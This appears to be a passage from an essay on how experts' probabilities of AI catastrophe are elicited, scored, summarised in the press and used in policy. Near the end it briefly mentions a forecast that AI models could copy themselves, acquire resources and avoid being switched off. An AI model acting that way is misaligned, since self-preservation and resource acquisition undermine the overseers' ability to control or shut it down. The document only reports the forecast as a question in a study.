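A large prize removes nearly all of her exaggeration when the panel is honest and agrees with her. If the honest panel says 2%, the same prize leads her to report 2.2% although she believes 10%, because the organiser is paying her to predict the answers of people who disagree with her. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody has a prior opinion, so that each forecaster's own evidence is also her best guess of what the others will say. That assumption does not fit people who have argued about AI risk for years and know that the others will give different answers.

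Keeping the comparison panel unbiased is also hard. Suppose two teams both believe the probability is 10%, but one wants to push the number up and the other is honest. Each team earns money for predicting the other's report. With no prize, they report 20% and 10%. With b at nine times a, they report 15.3% and 14.7%. The average is 15% in both cases, so the prize has only shifted about half of the exaggeration to the honest team. To prevent this, the organiser has to pay the comparison panel for predicting something other than the biased team's reports. In the 2021 experiment, the panel was paid for predicting the real outcome, which isn't available for AI catastrophe.

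These results assume that penalties grow with the square of the error, while the benefit of persuasion grows linearly. They also assume that forecasters correctly anticipate the panel's average, care equally about being right, and give reports that never reach 0% or 100%. If forecasters differ in how much they want to persuade, the average k replaces k, so inflators and deflators can cancel each other out. In a large survey, k may be small for someone who only wants to move the published mean, since one answer hardly affects it, but survey size would not change k for an expressive respondent.

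The most important unknown is a, which measures how much forecasters care about being exactly right. They may not care much on a question that nobody will ever check, and halving a doubles the distortion. If a is zero, each forecaster wants to report a slightly higher probability than the others, so the forecasts rise until they reach 100%.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies a more favourable case, in which the event does resolve. A city asks experts about the risk of a flood before deciding how much to spend on barriers, and some of them have ties to construction companies. The paper proves that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation if the decision responds to the experts' reports at all. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' outside interests divided by the budget,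 so doubling the budget can at best halve it. Asking more experts or making the decision less sensitive to their reports also helps.

Money works in their setting because the city eventually learns whether there was a flood, though it never works completely. They know of no scheme that pays people by comparing their reports with one another and also handles outside interests. Lehmann describes one called peer betting, in which people bet on what others will report. In Lehmann's model, larger rewards make people more truthful even when they have a reason to lie. But peer betting takes only yes-or-no answers, and the experiments used a guessing game and a survey about breaking infection-control rules. In the survey, it raised admissions of rule-breaking by 10%, which suggests that it can overcome embarrassment, but neither experiment tested it on people trying to change public policy.

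### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme in which each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. It pays her for an accurate prediction. It also pays her for her answer, according to the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave that answer to the share people predicted, so an answer earns money if it is more common than people expected.

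Suppose the question is whether the probability of AI catastrophe is at least 10%. Everyone knows that either 40% or 20% of researchers would honestly say yes, and considers the two equally likely. A researcher who would say yes treats her own opinion as evidence about the share. She is twice as likely to hold that opinion if the share is 40%, so she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is 40%, and predicts that 33% will say yes. By the same reasoning, a researcher who would say no predicts 29%.

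Everyone who said yes gains if the true share is 40%, because the average prediction is then only about 30%, and loses if the true share is 20%. The worried researcher thinks 40% is more likely, so she expects a score of about +0.05 for saying yes and −0.06 for saying no. The unworried researcher likewise expects to do better by saying no, and neither has to know which answer is correct.

The scheme depends on a common prior, meaning that people all agree on how likely each split of opinion is before they consider their own opinions. Lehmann notes that people in published data often have very different priors. In the example, suppose a sceptic is sure that only 20% of researchers are worried, while everyone else predicts about 30%. She expects "no" to be surprisingly common, so she would earn more by saying no even if she became worried. Honesty is also the best choice only if the others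 are honest, and the scheme has other equilibria in which everyone lies and earns at least as much.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to find the correct answer instead of to pay people. Their "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. Suppose 60% would say yes if it weren't the capital and 90% would if it were. Respondents know these percentages but not which case is real, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and it is right. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

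Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. All of those questions had answers that some respondents might know. Prelec and colleagues say that the answer best supported by the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading, and the evidence on AI catastrophe is certainly incomplete.

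Prelec and colleagues also warn about manipulation on controversial topics. Suppose 40% of a panel answer "yes" when asked whether the probability of AI catastrophe is at least 10%, and everyone predicts that 45% will. "No" is then the surprisingly popular answer, because "yes" got fewer votes than predicted. If a fifth of the panel predict 5% instead, the average prediction falls to 37% and "yes" wins, even though nobody has changed their vote. Prelec and colleagues recommend the Bayesian truth serum's payments to discourage this, but a campaigner might willingly give up a small bonus to change the result.

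*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* applies a similar idea to probabilities. One forecaster says 70% and expects the other to say 30%, while the other says 30% and expects the first to say the same. If one of them knows everything the other knows and more, it must be the first, because only she predicted the other's answer correctly. This reasoning is sound when both are honest and share a prior. But a campaigner who says 70% and correctly predicts that a sceptic will say 30% looks just as well informed.

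A simpler plan would give more weight to people who are good at predicting others' forecasts. This would have lowered the estimates in the XPT. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who were worst. But the plan would also give more weight to someone who inflates her own estimate if she knows her colleagues well enough to predict theirs.

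### Telling people that honesty pays

The Bayesian truth serum is hard to explain, so experimenters usually just tell people that they will earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works quite well. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, people claimed to recognise names that the experimenters had made up, and claimed more of them when they earned a little for each name. The assurance that honesty would pay removed almost all the extra false claims. In another experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give 47%.

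Results elsewhere were weaker. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good. 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical but came with the assurance. The effect appeared only among women and inexperienced respondents, which is a reason to doubt that the assurance would work on a panel of AI experts.

The name-recognition experiment comes closest to testing strategic reporting, because the experimenters gave people a reason to lie. But that reason was a payment of a few cents, whereas an AI researcher may think that lives depend on her answer. The assurance that honesty earns the most may also be false, since it holds only if everyone else is honest and the scheme's other assumptions are met. A survey of economists or computer scientists would probably include someone who knew about these conditions.

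Choice-matching, another scheme in Lehmann's review, pairs a question nobody can score with one that will resolve soon. A respondent is paid partly for her own short-term forecast and partly for the forecasts of people who gave the same long-term answer. She has a reason to answer the long-term question honestly because she expects people who share her view to be right about the short term. But for AI catastrophe, the two kinds of forecast seem only loosely connected, since near-term questions would barely have narrowed the gap between sceptics and worried forecasters in the 2023 project. A sceptic who expects the worried group to forecast next year's benchmarks just as well as her own group can give the worried group's long-term answer without expecting to earn less.

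### When a published median becomes the target

Narayanan and Kapoor object that reciprocal scoring may reward people for repeating old estimates. They say it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict one another than by seeking the truth. They doubt that effort helps much with AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence to find. And now that the XPT's medians are public, forecasters in the next tournament can predict one another better by starting from the old median and adjusting it slightly. The old median would then be what economists call a focal point, and the range of estimates could narrow from one tournament to the next even if nobody had learned anything.

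The model above, applied to forecasters with no wish to persuade, suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose a tournament publishes an average of 3%, and then events convince every forecaster that the probability is 20%. If each expects the others to repeat the last published figure, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about being right, the next tournament will publish 4.7% and the one after that 6.2%. The fifth tournament after the change will still publish just under 10%.

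*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" among 169 forecasters in the XPT, although they could earn money by persuading one another. Defenders of reciprocal scoring can point to this result, which shows that people don't automatically drift towards their colleagues' numbers. But the forecasters had no median from an earlier XPT to copy, so the result doesn't directly answer the objection.

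It is better to ask forecasters two questions. In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest "shadowing" every long-range question by asking forecasters both what they believe and what the other team's median will be. A forecaster can then copy the old median in the second answer and still give her own view in the first. They also consider skill at predicting others an imperfect substitute for accuracy, to be trusted only where it proves useful, for example by predicting things that can later be checked.

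Asking for her opinion separately keeps the focal point from influencing it, but the prize no longer applies to it. The XPT had much the same problem. *The Extinction Tournament*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that most of the money rewarded persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what others would say. A participant could compete honestly for all of these and still misreport her own probability of extinction without losing any prize money. The organiser can either pay for a forecast that may turn out to be a guess about other people, or ask for the belief without paying for it.

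### What LEAP asked and what it reported

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, at first confused these two kinds of answer by presenting a predicted share of panelists, 23%, as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the EA Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, set it out in detail. There were three questions in play:

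- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The panel answered the last of these. A footnote described the middle one, and the text reported the results as answers to the first.

The probability an expert gives an outcome can be far from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She therefore expects the panel's most common choice to be right in either case, so she also gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning the vote. But the average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. That is her best answer if the organisers penalise the squared error, as LEAP does. If they penalised the absolute error, her best answer would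 be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case that progress isn't rapid.

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question, including its scenarios, was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. So some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities and others predicted vote shares, and correcting the text can't separate them.

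The institute corrected the three passages that described the result. Ezra Karger, who works there, still defended asking about the panel, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Even if a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to have him predict what his colleagues will say, and the organisers can reward him for accuracy. Karger also argued that the report's main findings rested on other evidence too. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, which covered 18 questions.

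titotal's reply to the Bob example was that one number can't separate a view about AI from a view about the panel. A respondent who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Or he may think the panelists will choose at random. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and then asking one or two further questions about the panel that the organisers could score. A respondent could still shade her answer to the direct question without losing any money.

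## How policy summaries and press reports amplify or remove the distortion

Most people see these estimates in a news story or speech that quotes only one figure. The choice of figure can change the reported estimate more than dishonest respondents can. The 100-year version of AI Impacts' 2023 question had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, so a writer who quotes the mean reports a figure 9.4 points higher than one who quotes the median. If one respondent in twenty had inflated their answer by 60 points, the mean would have risen by only 3 points.

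*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a long overview of the subject, gives only the 14.4% figure. It also calls the outcome extinction, although the question covered permanent disempowerment too. But it labels the figure as a mean, which gives some warning to readers who know that extreme answers can skew a mean.

Most of the press reported the 5% median, which respondents who inflate their answers can hardly affect, but several outlets misdescribed it. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called it the "mean prediction", and IT Brew (2024) called it an "average estimate". The means ranged from 9% to 19.4%, depending on the question. A reader who thinks the average answer was 5% would not guess that, as Grace and colleagues report, one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

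Semafor reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, but 57.8% of respondents gave a chance of *at least* 5%, which includes everyone who answered 50% or 90%. Semafor also described nearly 58% as agreeing that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences, but someone who answers 3% also thinks it could. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, in which "median 5%" becomes "about 5% of researchers expect disaster".

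### Half of whom?

In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked New York Times readers in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

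The essay links to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two machine learning conferences in 2021, whether or not they worked for a leading company, and 738 replied. It asked only some of them directly about extinction. The main wording got 149 answers, with a median of 5%. The wording about human inability to control AI got 162 answers, with a median of 10%, and is almost certainly the source of the "half".

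Harris's own talk appears to refer to the same question. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes a version in which Harris kept the phrase "from our inability to control AI" but left out disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark left out both, and Futurism repeated his sentence that "half of AI researchers" give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. Stuff (2023) repeated the figure of 700 from the New York Times essay. A result based on 162 answers was thus attributed first to 700 respondents and then to AI researchers in general.

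Sundin found in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 81 of the 162 answers were 10% or more. The count was probably slightly higher, because exactly 81 would normally put the median below 10%. Sundin then calculated a response rate of 4% by dividing 162 by the 4,271 people contacted, and dismissed the result on that basis.

That criticism is mistaken. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that the software randomly chose which respondents would see the question; the others hadn't skipped it. The response rate that matters for selection bias is the survey's 17%. The small subset does make the result less precise, and with 162 answers the 95% margin of error on "half" is about 8 points either way. But in the 2023 survey, four times as many people saw the same wording, and 51% of them gave at least 10%.

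Sundin has a better point about wording, since campaigners had picked the question with the higher median. But the medians exaggerate the difference between the answers to the two questions. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the main wording, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control wording. That difference is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, because 47% is just below half and 51% is just above it. It would have been accurate to report that "nearly half" of respondents gave at least 10% on the main question.

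The 2022 survey could have supplied very different headlines:

| Possible headline | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half see at least a 10% chance | Loss of control | 162 |
| Researchers put the risk at 20.5% (mean) | Loss of control | 162 |
| Researchers put the risk at 15.7% (mean) | Main wording | 149 |
| Researchers put the risk at 5% (median) | Main wording | 149 |
| 48% see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Five outcomes | 559 |
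| A quarter see no chance of an extremely bad outcome | Five outcomes | 559 |

Sundin makes the same point by suggesting a cheerful headline, "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!", because 110 of the 559 respondents gave extremely good outcomes at least a 50% chance. Only 50 gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance.

All of these headlines could have appeared even if every respondent had answered honestly. If 5% of the people who got the loss-of-control question had misreported, those eight people could have moved the "half" figure by at most five percentage points. The larger error is writing "AI researchers" instead of "respondents", because 83% of those contacted didn't reply.

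The choice of survey year also affects the reported share. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the older survey's 48% and applies it to all 738 respondents, which would make about 354 worried people instead of about 268. The share on the same question in 2023 was 38%, so quoting the older survey adds ten points, as much as if a tenth of the newer sample had raised their answers to 10%.

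### Twelve names without dates

After the survey mean, Grey and Segerie list twelve well-known people and their estimates, from 99.9% for Yampolskiy to 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. The undated figures come from Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and a 2025 paper by Field. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many of the twelve gave no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe.

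A reader skimming the list will form an impression of what experts think, even though it gives no average. If we take the midpoint of each range and read "more than 80%" as 80%, the mean is about 38% and the median is 20%. The survey quoted just above it had a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%. People get onto such lists by stating a number in public and having others repeat it, so a researcher who privately believes 3% and never mentions it won't appear.

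Even when everyone reports honestly, old figures can distort a list as much as lies can. Grey and Segerie list Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%. In a 2023 statement quoted on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hendrycks adds that his figure was about 20% two years earlier. Using the earlier number would lower the mean of the list by five points.

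The entries also vary by compiler. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.9% here but 99.99% in Scribner's list, a tenfold increase in the odds. LeCun's is below 0.01% here, while Scribner gives no figure for him. Axios sets Hinton's 10–20% for extinction beside a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

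People have the most to gain by shading their answers on a public list, because the full number appears next to their name. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an essay for TIME titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The summary above the essay gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026). Irving was writing to persuade, which is a reason to ask how he reached 50% but not evidence that he believes something else.

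Attaching names to estimates may make people more careful, but the social pressure this creates does not necessarily favour accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, put the probability of doom at 70% in 2023 and called people below about 20% "very unreasonable". Anyone who wants his approval therefore has a reason not to report a number below that.

### From a post on X to the prime minister

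In September 2026 more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligent AI. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a one-paragraph digest of a Guardian story, reports that the lawmakers' call followed warnings from experts, "including one Anthropic employee", of an over 10% chance that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The employee is evidently Hubinger, whose post had spread worldwide that week. The percentage therefore comes from one man's stated opinion, and if he had shaded it by five points, the published figure would be off by the same amount.

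BriefTea's wording could give the impression that several experts had independently arrived at 10%. It also leaves out Hubinger's deadline, which the Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept in its headline as "in the next 10 years". Without the deadline, a reader may take 10% as the total risk. If the danger stayed at 10% per decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%. Even if the danger doesn't stay constant, omitting the deadline could change the meaning more than most lies would, and here it makes the warning sound milder.

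The timing doesn't show that the signatories relied on Hubinger's number. Someone can support a ban because they distrust AI companies or think any serious chance of extinction is too high. In those cases, correcting the number from 10% to 5% wouldn't change their vote.

### Should governments use the figures at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore pooled answers from simple surveys. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to explain where that probability came from.

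Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can reliably estimate the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. Astronomers can combine physics with the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will behave. That leaves forecasters with their own judgment, and there is no track record to show who is good at judging this. Pooling doesn't solve the problem, because most forecasters might share the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to the XPT, which published its forecasters' reasoning, though they wouldn't base policy on its numbers either.

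The usual reply is that doing nothing also requires a guess. AI Impacts argues that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already guessing the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not it writes down a number. It thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

P(doom) alone doesn't show whether a ban is worthwhile, because that also depends on how much the ban would lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the losses from a ban would be 1% as large as those from the catastrophe. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. A government that refuses the ban on these grounds expects a smaller reduction. It could believe the risk is 20% and still refuse, because it expects other countries to build the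 technology anyway.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that people rarely specify whether their estimate assumes that anybody will act to prevent the catastrophe. The chance that an asteroid wipes us out is lower if we count on deflecting it, but that would be a poor reason to cancel the deflection. Likewise, one forecaster might answer 5% because she expects strict regulation and another might answer 20% because he assumes none, even though they agree about everything else. A minister who uses the 5% to argue against regulation has overlooked that the estimate assumes regulation.

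Another reader objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. This claim requires less precision than a percentage, but it is still a forecast about an unprecedented event and needs the justification they demand from others. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

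Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They would examine underestimates only if people began to justify restrictive policies with low estimates. But low estimates can also influence policy by persuading a government to leave things as they are. If officials rely on these estimates, someone has to check whether they are too low.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, for example, has a headline saying that its survey "suggests not". The centre asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers are good evidence of researchers' priorities but poor evidence of the probability they give to extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may still worry most about disinformation because it is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey,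 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and large shares of respondents also gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts reports a 4% response rate for what appears to be the same UCL survey, compared with 15% for its own. A critic who rejects the "half" claim because of who answered and what they were asked should be at least as wary of the UCL claim.

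Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends a more modest use of the numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he points out that congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but people rarely state the probability they are assuming. With published estimates, they can say how far they disagree and why, even if every estimate is wrong.

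The institute's project with sceptics and worried forecasters shows how this can work. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. Yet both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas, and the worried group gave 88%, so they had little reason to argue about whether such AI is possible.

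The estimates also showed some evidence that would change the sceptics' minds. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A government could learn more from that answer than from either group's headline figure, because it gives officials something to watch for.

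Strategic reports would undermine this use as well. If a sceptic believed 5% but reported 0.1%, the organisers could spend months trying to explain a disagreement that was mostly invented. Karger compares the estimates with long-running surveys of inflation forecasts, but the actual inflation rate soon exposes a bad forecast, and estimates of AI catastrophe lack that quick check. Karger also concedes that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him on that point.

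### What people do with 15%

People can interpret the same probability differently once it reaches a decision-maker. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recount this, would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower. Khan's 15% is close to the AI Impacts mean of 16.2%, and higher than the 10% chance of a crash that Harari and colleagues, in an analogy for AI risk, thought should stop people from boarding an aeroplane.

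A respondent who exaggerates by five points can't be sure how readers will react, because one may find 15% comforting while another finds 10% intolerable. Axios reports that people inside AI companies can use a 10% p(doom) to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while outsiders increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

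Some people do put the numbers into a calculation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He presents the 0.1% as a hypothetical, and none of the surveys includes a question about how much mathematicians could reduce the risk.

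Suppose instead that the institute could remove one hundredth of whatever risk exists. At a risk of 10%, that would save eight million lives on average, but at the superforecasters' 0.38% it would save about 300,000. Exaggerating the risk therefore inflates the expected number of lives saved in the same proportion. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation for a similar reason, which is that even a poorly supported estimate of 1% seems to justify drastic measures when billions of lives are at stake.

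They would rather people stopped using numbers for this purpose, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement for its bluntness, although they disagree with it. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gives no probability, so its signatories had no percentage to overstate or understate. But Hendrycks signed it with a p(doom) above 80%, and someone at 2%, or a self-described optimist like Khan, could have signed it just as sincerely.
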